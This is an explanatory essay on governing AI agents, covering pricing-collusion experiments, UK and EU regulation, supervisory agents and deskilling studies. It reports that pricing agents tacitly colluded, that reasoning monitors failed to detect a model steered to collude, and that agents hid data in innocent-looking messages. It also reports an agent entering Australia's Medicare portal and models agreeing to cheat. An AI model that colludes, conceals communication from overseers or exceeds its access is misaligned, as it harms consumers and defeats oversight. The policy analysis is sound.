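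Newer models still show this behaviour. Bichler and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model. In a single run with reasoning switched off, two agents held the maximum price almost throughout and split the profit. In a single run with moderate reasoning, they still made about 90% of a monopolist's profit, but one agent took nearly all of it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 chose pricing rules instead of individual prices. Most settled on a high opening price followed by tit-for-tat, in which a seller copies its rival's last move, and the pattern was strongest when the models used extended reasoning.

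None of these experiments included the strongest models on sale in late 2026, and all the markets were much simpler than real ones. The best evidence from outside the laboratory involves older software. Lee cites research that found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

### Why tacit collusion is hard to prosecute

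Competition law mostly punishes agreements between firms. In Britain, the main ban in the Competition Act 1998 applies to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser kind of coordination. The ban still applies when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do it. It fined one of them, Trod, £163,371, according to the law firm Bristows.

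Firms can also break the law by sharing sensitive information through a third party. TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law* describes a CMA investigation into hotels that allegedly shared pricing data through a tool run by another company, CoStar. Investigators in such a case can look for the data that was shared, but the agents in the experiments shared only public prices.

There may also be no guilty intention to find. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it said it would not. A merchant who asked the same question and believed the answer would have acted in good faith, even if their agent then kept prices high.

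An agent's written reasoning may not reveal whether it is colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that researchers altered the internal workings of a small DeepSeek model to make its pricing range from almost perfect competition to strong collusion. Another model read its written reasoning and estimated the chance that it was colluding, but the average estimate stayed between 32% and 34% throughout. Six other models did no better at detecting the change. A firm could therefore keep a complete log of what its agent wrote and still have no evidence of whether the agent colluded.

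A court willing to punish the outcome would still have to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened at the highest price and did the most to raise the other models' prices, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. A penalty for leading prices upward would therefore fall on a firm that gained relatively little. Taking away the extra profit would affect the followers most, even though they had undercut the leader.

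A serious argument for leaving the law alone is that managers may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and decide not to start a price war, so punishing a firm because its software does the same would hold machines to a stricter standard. *Collusion Risks* replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain, not because it is harmless. This reply has some force because agents in the experiments sustained tacit collusion easily. But high prices can also reflect high costs or scarce supply, so a court that inferred collusion from prices alone would punish some innocent firms.

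Bichler and colleagues propose certifying pricing agents before firms use them, by running them in realistic markets with tests that developers haven't seen. The tests would vary the rivals and the information available, because an agent that competes in one setting may not in another. The number of settings grows quickly. With four models and two ways of setting up each, there are eight kinds of agent, and a seller with three competitors could face 120 different combinations of them. An agent could pass tests on a sample of these and still meet an untested combination in use.

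A market investigation looks like a better tool for this problem. It lets the CMA examine a whole market and impose remedies, such as changing what pricing agents can see, without having to prove that firms reached an understanding. But it acts after customers have overpaid, and it needs detailed price records and staff who can interpret them. The records must be detailed because average prices would show the harm to customers but not its cause. Bichler and colleagues found that the same average can come from steady high prices, repeated cycles, or one seller undercutting another.

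### The British guidance of March 2026

The CMA published two pieces of advice within a week. Its consumer law guidance of 9 March, which makes firms answer for agents as they do for employees, sets out four things for a business to do:

- **Tell customers** that they are dealing with an AI agent if knowing this might affect their decisions.
- **Train and test** the agent to respect customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts.
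- **Monitor** its work, with a person regularly checking that its decisions are correct.
- **Fix problems quickly**, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds should build in the law on faulty goods and its own returns policy, then have someone with suitable experience review the agent's conversations. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, the shop should change the agent's instructions at once. An agent that recommends deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Of these measures, disclosure is the most useful against hidden steering, because customers can't ask about a commission they don't know exists.

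The guidance covers how a business treats its customers but doesn't address how high its prices are. A firm could label its agent, honour every refund and advertise accurately while the agent kept prices near the monopoly level. A human reviewer might approve each price without seeing anything wrong, because the harm comes from the pattern of prices across several firms.

In its competition advice, *AI and collusion* (2026), published five days earlier, the CMA tells firms not to share sensitive information with rivals, directly or through a pricing supplier, and to take care when using the same algorithm as a competitor. Firms may also need to audit the data behind their prices, test how their agents respond to different wording, and consider explicitly telling them not to collude. Firms that break competition law face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, and individuals can be disqualified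 as directors or criminally convicted.

An instruction not to collude is easy to add, but a firm has to test whether it works with its model. It worked with GPT-5-mini, but *Collusion Risks* reports that when a small DeepSeek model was given a similar instruction, average prices rose from $1.67 to $1.90 and profits fell, leaving both firms and customers worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better. Keppo and colleagues also point out that firms may have little reason to add the instruction, and that authorities may be unable to verify it.

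The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and leniency to firms that report their own involvement. Both measures rely on somebody knowing about the wrongdoing, so they suit the hotel case much better than tacit collusion between agents. Secret messages between agents fall between these two cases. The CMA notes experiments in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Investigators might find such a message, but they would still have to decode it and show which firm was responsible.

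### When the buyers are agents too

Shopping agents could make markets more competitive because an agent can ask thirty restaurants about their menus, parking and prices, while a person might compare only three. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulation at Microsoft to test how well this works. Customers' agents searched for businesses, messaged the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The researchers invented the customers and the businesses, which included Mexican restaurants and building contractors, so they knew which deal would have suited each customer best.

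The leading models of the time came close to the best possible results when the search system found suitable businesses for them, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage than offering better quality.

If real shopping agents behave this way, a restaurant will gain more by sending offers faster than by improving its food. A marketplace could correct this by collecting offers for a minute and presenting them together in random order. But a marketplace that sells priority to businesses would have a reason not to, so rules on marketplaces may do more than advice to individual shops. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* reports that British regulators are assessing whether existing powers, including conduct requirements for firms with "strategic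 market status", could apply to markets that use agents.

Better-informed buyers may still bargain on unequal terms. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users, as also happened in Project Deal. They expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, so small advantages would add up to large ones. At Project Deal's gap of $2.45 per purchase, a household whose weaker agent made 200 purchases a year would pay $490 more, and people who can't afford a better agent are the least able to bear that expense.

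Requiring sellers to offer everyone the same price would protect households with less capable agents from bad bargaining, but it would also prevent discounts for people who need them. Governments could also make a reasonably capable agent available to everyone, as some countries do with basic bank accounts. This would narrow the gap but not close it, because wealthier users could still buy better agents.

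### Three designs for agent markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a more ambitious answer to unequal bargaining, based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work on fairness. Every user would get the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power or data. The result would be fair if no user preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a condition Dworkin called the "envy test".

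For example, suppose two users each have 100 credits and want the same holiday flat. It is worth 90 credits to Ben and 30 to Ana, so Ben's agent pays Ana's agent 40 credits to let him have it. Ben now has the flat and 60 credits, worth 150 to him in total, so he wouldn't swap with Ana, who has 140 credits. Ana values what Ben has at 90, so she wouldn't swap either.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may still bid better. If Ben's agent negotiates better and gets Ana's to accept 10 credits, Ana ends up with 110 credits, while Ben has the flat and 90 credits, which Ana values at 120 in total. The deal then fails the test even though both users started with equal budgets. The scheme also does nothing for people who have no agent or don't want one, and an equal budget may be too small for someone with a disability who needs more help.

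A second design, the "mission economy", would build markets around a public goal. Agents working on a disease, for example, could pay each other for data and experiments, with rewards passed back along the chain to every agent whose work contributed. A government could fund the reward without deciding in advance which laboratory or method should get the money.

Agents will pursue whatever the market pays for. If a government paid for each home insulated, agents would look for the cheapest homes to insulate, and might leave out the draughty flats that need it most. Paying for measured energy savings would be better, especially if officials held back part of the money until an inspection, but small firms can't always afford to wait for payment. Research is even harder to reward by results, because the value of a discovery may not be clear for years. Mission markets therefore suit goals with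 results that someone can check, and voters or their representatives still have to choose the goals.

The third design limits the connection between agent markets and the human economy. Agents would trade in their own currency, and people would supervise its exchange for ordinary money. If a fault made prices collapse in the agent markets, supervisors could slow or stop the exchange before losses spread to wages and savings. Risky sectors could begin with a sealed test market and open it gradually.

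However, an exchange that stops conversions also traps users' money. If people expected a stop, they would rush to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, which could cause the crisis the barrier was meant to contain. Traders would also have a reason to set up unofficial exchanges. Many agents would never enter the special market, since they can already buy through ordinary web pages with ordinary money. Limits seem more practical at points agents can't easily avoid, such as banks and payment networks, where a cap on an agent's hourly spending would work in any currency.

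### Whether competition can do the job

The opposing view is that entrepreneurs will discipline agents better than regulators can. If existing sellers keep prices high, a newcomer can undercut them and take their customers. The experiments mostly leave this out because they fix the number of sellers at the start. Real buyers can also wait, switch products or send their own agents to look for a better deal. Regulators don't know what the right price is, and certification would cost a new firm about as much as a large one, which has far more sales to cover the expense.

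Some of the evidence supports this view. Bichler and colleagues set a high-pricing agent against a conventional program that learned from its rival's prices. The program charged slightly less, took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds and eventually brought both prices down. Against several simpler programs, the language-model agents that worked from summaries earned more by charging less. Firms can therefore profit from agents that lower prices as well as from those that raise them, so a ban on pricing agents would remove both the benefit to customers and the harm.

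But undercutting doesn't always bring prices down. In one of the Gemini 3 Flash runs, an agent priced just below its rival in a third of the final rounds and matched it in the rest. It took 66% of the profit, but the rival never responded, so customers kept paying almost the monopoly price. An entrepreneur might prefer that arrangement to a price war, particularly if they use an off-the-shelf model that tends to avoid one. Markets such as local petrol or rail travel also have few potential newcomers.

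Competition does even less to prevent harms that customers don't bear or can't see. A shop gains nothing from paying for safety checks that protect strangers, or from making a better offer to a shopping agent that picks the first one it receives. The best argument for relying on entrepreneurs therefore also supports rules that let them enter the market. Authorities can block mergers that leave too few sellers, and Keppo and colleagues suggest checking whether a merger would also give the remaining firms similar pricing objectives. Such rules let firms set their own prices, and cost a newcomer much less than certifying every agent it wants to use.

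## Equipping public regulators to supervise agents

A merger rule or a cap on an agent's spending works only if some public body can find out who is breaking it and make them stop. That takes legal powers, information about what agents are doing, and staff who can understand it. The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to provide these for AI. It became law in August 2024 and covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. But the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before agents were in wide use, and the duties that matter most for agents have yet to take effect.

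### How the AI Act classifies an agent

Nearly all agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and the courts. If a retailer has one agent that reorders stock and another that picks staff for redundancy, only the second is high-risk.

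Relying on intention causes problems with general-purpose agents. A company that sells an agent for "office work" may never have meant it to choose people for dismissal, but a customer could set it up to do so in an afternoon. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is still unsettled whether the provider's own description is decisive. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

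A provider can still keep its agent out of the high-risk category by consistently excluding those uses. If a retailer uses the agent for redundancies anyway, the retailer legally becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties. Amendments adopted in June 2026 normally require the original company to help by handing over technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing, but not if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The same wording could therefore keep the agent out of the category and exempt the company from helping a customer who puts it to high-risk use. A small retailer would then have to document and test a system without access to its inner workings.

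Careful providers can also struggle to classify their systems. In a study of 106 uses of AI that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent that trains a company's staff on the job falls under vocational training. The Act mostly lets providers classify and assess their own systems without official approval, so the company that would bear the cost of a high-risk label usually decides first whether the label applies.

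Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, whatever their customers do. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice explains how. It has 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign. Under the code, developers should test a model as an agent, with tools and a goal to pursue over time. The code also mentions safeguards such as ways of identifying agents, but developers decide whether they are suitable.

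### What human oversight asks for, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a "safe state". Deployers must assign oversight to people with the right competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

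Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between these duties. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. A regulator could reply that deployers must follow the provider's instructions, including those on oversight. Reed and colleagues read the duty to suspend as absolute, but it applies only once somebody notices a problem. A company could arguably comply by appointing a well-trained overseer, even if it sent that person 20,000 actions a day to review.

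A stop button also helps less when an agent has already acted. If someone halts the redundancy agent after it has sent half the notices, some staff have already lost their jobs, and the halt doesn't leave things in a safe state.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The June amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards on how to comply were late and were expected to be finished only in the last quarter of 2026. It would have been unfair to penalise firms for failing to meet standards that didn't exist. Still, by December 2027 more than six years will have passed since the Commission's proposal, and companies will have built many of their working practices around agents.

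### Why product rules fit agents badly

The Act treats AI as products whose risks a company can assess before selling them, but an agent's risk depends heavily on what happens after the sale. An agent that arranges meetings becomes far more dangerous when someone connects it to the payroll system, even though its model is unchanged and its paperwork is still accurate. British online safety law has a similar limit. Reed and colleagues describe how the media regulator, Ofcom, could investigate whether the platform X had dealt with the risk of illegal AI-generated images reaching its users, but not how the standalone Grok service created them.

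Responsibility is also divided among the many companies in an agent's supply chain. Under the Act, each company should pass on the information the next one needs, but commercial secrecy discourages this, as it does in liability cases. The makers of tools that agents use, such as payment connectors, fall outside the Act's main categories, so their duties depend mostly on private contracts. Providers must report serious incidents only where they can establish a causal link to their system, which is hard when several companies' software interacted. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information already collected under the Act in one central body. That body could then at least compare reports about different parts of the same chain.

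Their other main criticism is that regulators check agents only occasionally. An accurate report can be out of date a month after a company files it, because new tools and tasks have changed what the agent does. The Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights is also done only once or periodically, and most private employers don't have to carry one out, even for a system that selects people for dismissal.

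These are good reasons to add to the Act but weak reasons to abandon it. A retailer that buys a redundancy agent will still be better off if the seller has had to document the agent's limits, keep logs and provide a way to stop it.

### Who enforces the Act

National market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that a company builds on its own model. If a software firm builds a hiring agent on another company's model, the agent and the model have different supervisors.

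The regulators have considerable legal powers. They can demand documents and data, inspect premises without warning, impose fines and order a product off the market. In some circumstances they can obtain source code or ask online services to cut off access to a system. Citizens can complain to the authorities, but the Act gives them no right to sue a company for breaking it. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on whether the regulators have enough capable staff.

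In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff, against a goal of 140. They were spread across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, had 30 staff working almost entirely on the risks of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues also compared base salaries for technical specialists.

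| Employer | Yearly base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The table somewhat overstates the AI Office's disadvantage, because EU officials pay an EU tax in place of national income tax and often receive allowances. The disadvantage is still large, and slow recruitment adds to it. Paying 100 specialists $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which the EU could easily afford. It is harder to change the Commission's pay scales and hiring rules, which were designed for career officials. The Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs to test advanced models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

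### Supervising agents while they run

Suppose a bank's loan agent starts rejecting nearly everyone from one town after a model update on a Monday morning. A regulator that receives the agent's decisions as they happen could notice by that afternoon, while one that relies on the bank's annual report may not find out until the following spring.

Reed and colleagues argue for this kind of supervision, in which reviewers would have access to logs, test results and documents while the system is operating, with clear rules about whom to alert when something looks wrong. They mention a power to suspend the system only as a possibility. Such a power would need to be used carefully, because if 30 banks use the same payment agent, suspending it could stop wages from arriving. A regulator would often do better to block one function or order a return to the previous version, for a few days at a time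 and with a quick right of appeal. It would still need the power to stop an agent completely when those measures fail.

Companies have a reason to resist thorough monitoring of their agents, because it produces evidence that a regulator can use against them, while a firm that monitors less can plead ignorance. A legal duty to keep logs would help only if the regulator treated missing logs as a breach in themselves, with a penalty at least as high as the one the firm might be trying to avoid.

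Reed and colleagues would also extend duties along the supply chain, and British financial regulation offers two ways. The FCA already expects financial firms that outsource important work to require suppliers, by contract, to disclose significant problems, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. The Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the main model developers to become candidates for designation. However, this regime is designed to protect financial stability, so it would do little for an individual customer whom an agent wrongly refused a loan.

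They doubt that regulators have enough expertise to work out system-wide risks from all this information, and suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to do the analysis. Microsoft, which such duties would affect, funded the research. The providers probably understand their models best, but a regulator that relied on their analysis could not independently tell when they had left something out. It would be safer to require providers to supply the analysis and to pay for public specialists to check it.

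Supervisors also need a standard to judge agents by. Reed and colleagues propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, much as self-driving vehicles are expected under British law to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard works well for judging one decision, but less well when agents at 30 banks make the same mistake at once, which separate loan officers would be unlikely to do.

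### Using agents to supervise agents

Regulators could not realistically hire enough officials to read every agent's logs as they arrive. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, recommends that the FCA use its own agents to sort firms' submissions, test the evidence, ask for missing information and look for patterns across the market. If an update to a widely used model made it slightly worse at assessing debt, each lender might see a change too small to investigate, but a supervisor comparing hundreds of lenders could see that their assessments had all changed in the same week.

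Mills describes a scale of autonomy that runs from AI as a simple tool to AI that acts continuously while people observe. The FCA's agents would operate one level below the top. They could prepare an action, but a person would have to approve it, and people would decide when to intervene or take enforcement action. The regulator seems to agree. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that it plans to become an "agentic regulator", and EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants difficult judgements to remain with human specialists.

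Mills would have the FCA's own staff supervise the regulator's agents and hold its systems to the standards it expects of firms. This is a sensible minimum, but staff can approve actions too quickly, just as a company's reviewers can. They may also never see the most damaging mistakes, because nobody has a reason to look again at a firm that an agent has wrongly cleared. A wrong recommendation to act against a firm is easier to catch, since a person examines the case and the firm objects.

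The FCA's agents might also share blind spots with the agents they supervise if both run on the same model. Mills expects firms' agents to communicate with the FCA's, which would give firms many chances to learn what satisfies the regulator. An agent would be a poor supervisor if it accepted false evidence that was well presented, as the newsroom vending agents accepted forged board minutes.

Parliament's Treasury Committee can already question the FCA's leaders, the National Audit Office can examine its work, and firms can challenge many of its decisions before a tribunal. But firms won't appeal against being cleared, so an outside auditor would need access to a random sample of cleared cases and to logs that the FCA can't alter. A second agent assigned to watch the first would also need checking, so at some point a person has to check the work and answer for it to people whom voters can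 remove.

### Regulatory markets

Governments could instead get expertise through a market. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. A government might, for instance, set a maximum rate of wrongful loan refusals. Every lender that used an agent would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would design its own rules and tests and enforce them on its clients. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

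This differs from an ordinary audit because the private body writes the detailed rules as well as checking compliance with them. It could pay market salaries and change its tests within weeks of a new model's release. It could also hold licences in several countries, so an international firm would not have to face a different inspector in each.

An obvious objection to private regulators is that they could come to serve the firms they oversee, a problem called capture, because they would depend on those firms for income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The certifier TrustARC had the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

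Supporters of regulatory markets can reply that public regulators get captured too, and that rating agencies had little to fear from the government if their ratings were wrong. In a regulatory market, a lenient private regulator could lose its licence. That threat is weaker when more of the regulator's income comes from a single client. A regulator with 50 clients that each pay £200,000 a year earns £10 million. If it passes a dangerous agent to avoid losing one client, it protects £200,000 but risks the whole £10 million, so leniency loses money on average once the chance of losing the licence exceeds 2%. If one large client provides half the income, that chance has to exceed 50%.

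The reply is therefore much stronger for the thousands of small firms that use agents than for the few companies that develop the leading models. A government could help by assigning regulators to firms at random, or by limiting how much of a regulator's income may come from one client. It would also need measurable outcomes. It can estimate wrongful loan refusals by rechecking a sample, but it can't wait to count rare disasters, and it may never notice agents that keep prices high without an agreement. The scheme would still require public experts, because someone in government has to judge the private regulators.

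### How other countries approach agents

Singapore was early to issue guidance specifically for agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework that advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and tell users what their responsibilities are. The government can revise such guidance quickly, and firms that follow it get practical help, but others can ignore it as long as they don't break any laws.

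China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Companies offering services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all services offered to the public must follow strict limits on content. The rules exempt companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, so they miss much of the delegation to AI inside firms. China also shows that a state can have strong control over AI without that control being democratic, because its citizens can't vote out the people who set the rules.

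The United States has no general federal law comparable to the AI Act. California and New York have laws aimed at large developers of advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this approach avoids having to classify each system but may miss capable agents from smaller companies. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

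| Place | Main approach | Main gap for agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding rules based on risk | High-risk duties not yet in force |
| UK | Existing regulators apply existing law | Powers end at each regulator's boundary |
| Singapore | Voluntary guidance on agents | Careless firms can ignore it |
| China | Registration, assessment and content rules | Internal company use; no accountability to voters |
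| US | State laws and existing federal law | Smaller developers and many deployers |

The American case against strong regulation is worth taking seriously. Fraud, discrimination and consumer law already apply to firms that use agents. Detailed rules written too early may fit the technology badly, and the EU's difficulties with general-purpose agents and missed deadlines are good evidence of this. Compliance costs also burden start-ups most, so regulation may protect the larger firms it was meant to restrain. Opponents of regulation also fear that slowing American developers would let China take the lead in AI.

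The argument about China is strongest for rules that would delay the most capable models, and has little bearing on whether a retailer should have a manager review an agent's list of redundancies. The complaint that companies face a different law in every state is at least as good a reason for a single federal law as for having none. The point about early rules is harder to answer. It favours duties that remain useful as agents change, such as keeping logs and reporting incidents, over long lists of product categories.

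### The Manchester Compact and the limits of national rules

Britain hopes to get countries with these different approaches to agree on a minimum. It chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
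- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Governments that signed would presumably have to give outside experts access to developers and set up a channel for incident reports. The announcement doesn't say whether the compact would be binding or what would happen to a country that broke it, and G20 agreements are usually political promises. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The first aim may be the hardest to meet. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that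 there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Waiting may spare companies from British rules that would soon have to change, but it also lets any reluctant G20 member delay protection for people in Britain. Reporting duties and funding for regulators don't need other countries' consent, so there is little reason to delay them.

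A single country can do a lot to regulate an agent whose developer, server and customers are in different places. It can regulate the activity wherever the company is based, as the AI Act does when people in the EU use a system's output. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Their agents could have to comply with financial regulation if they arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A government could also require banks and payment networks in its territory to refuse payments from agents that can't show a valid mandate.

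This approach has limits. Reed and colleagues warn that governments may object when another country regulates their companies, and that a developer could face contradictory demands from dozens of regulators. Companies may stop offering their services in a small country that asks for too much. Some agents also cause harm in countries where they are not sold. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was running inside the company, where Australian officials could not monitor it. Australia can still require OpenAI to report such breaches promptly as a condition of selling ChatGPT to Australians, but it has no such leverage over a developer without customers there.

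## Keeping a workforce that can understand, correct and refuse

Australian officials learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, because only people inside the company could see what its agent had done. Employees often know about problems in a business long before any regulator does, and some problems never become known outside the company unless an employee speaks up.

Educated workers help govern markets in three ways. They notice errors because they know what the work should look like. They can refuse an unlawful order or report it. They also bargain with employers and vote with some knowledge of how firms operate.

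The fraud at the American telecoms company WorldCom shows that employees who understand their work can expose wrongdoing, but may still give in to pressure to take part in it. In 2002, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper found that managers had booked $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. The auditors recognised the false entries because they knew how such costs should be recorded. Betty Vinson, an accountant at the company, had known earlier. She objected to making false entries and considered resigning, but she made them when her superiors insisted, and she later went to prison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange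 Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

Automation most directly threatens workers' ability to refuse. Vinson's superiors needed somebody to make the entries, and she could have said no. If an agent keeps the ledger, superiors don't have to ask an employee, and the models that Köbis and colleagues tested mostly cheated when asked, while about half of people refused. Reporting wrongdoing also requires a witness, although an agent's log may give a witness better evidence than memory would.

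The ability to notice errors fades more slowly. Firms will keep some people to check agents' work, but those people may understand the work less well if they have never done it themselves. Workers' bargaining power depends on how much their employer needs them. They can vote whether or not they are needed, but fewer voters will know from experience how a payroll department or a loan desk works.

### Whether people learn the work they supervise

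Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz everyone then took without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. (The paper gives the raw difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 these averages imply.) The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

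The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that somebody checking an agent's code needs most. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible reason for the wider gap is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

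| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by handing everything over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
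| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. But people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

The trial lasted about an hour and tested whether people picked up a new skill, so it provides little evidence about whether they would lose one they already had, or whether they would have caught up within a month in a job that required Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need less input from the user.

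A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), did use an agent. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and others with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built a better first version but understood their own code much less. When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the others, despite starting from better code. Because both groups used AI, the experiment doesn't show how either would have compared with students who had none.

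When students used the agent, the weak programmers handed in code as accurate as the strong programmers' but understood it less. This should worry employers, because a manager who judges staff by their output would not be able to tell who could supervise the agent. The students were aware of the problem, but as a group they still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

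Similar effects appear outside software. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading with 1,222 people. In the better controlled of the two arithmetic experiments, people who had worked through fraction problems with AI later solved 71% of the final problems without it, compared with 77% for people who never had AI. They also gave up slightly more often, but that difference could be due to chance. The drop was mostly among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so people with more at stake might have tried harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where later performance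 depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help.

It is much less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, from Poland. After four centres introduced AI that flags suspicious growths during colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% three months earlier. The result is contested because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

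A Norwegian trial then looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before. The trial wasn't randomised, and its margin of error still allows for a fall of about a quarter in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp. In both countries the doctors still performed the whole procedure while software highlighted parts of the screen, so they kept far more practice than people would if an agent took over their job.

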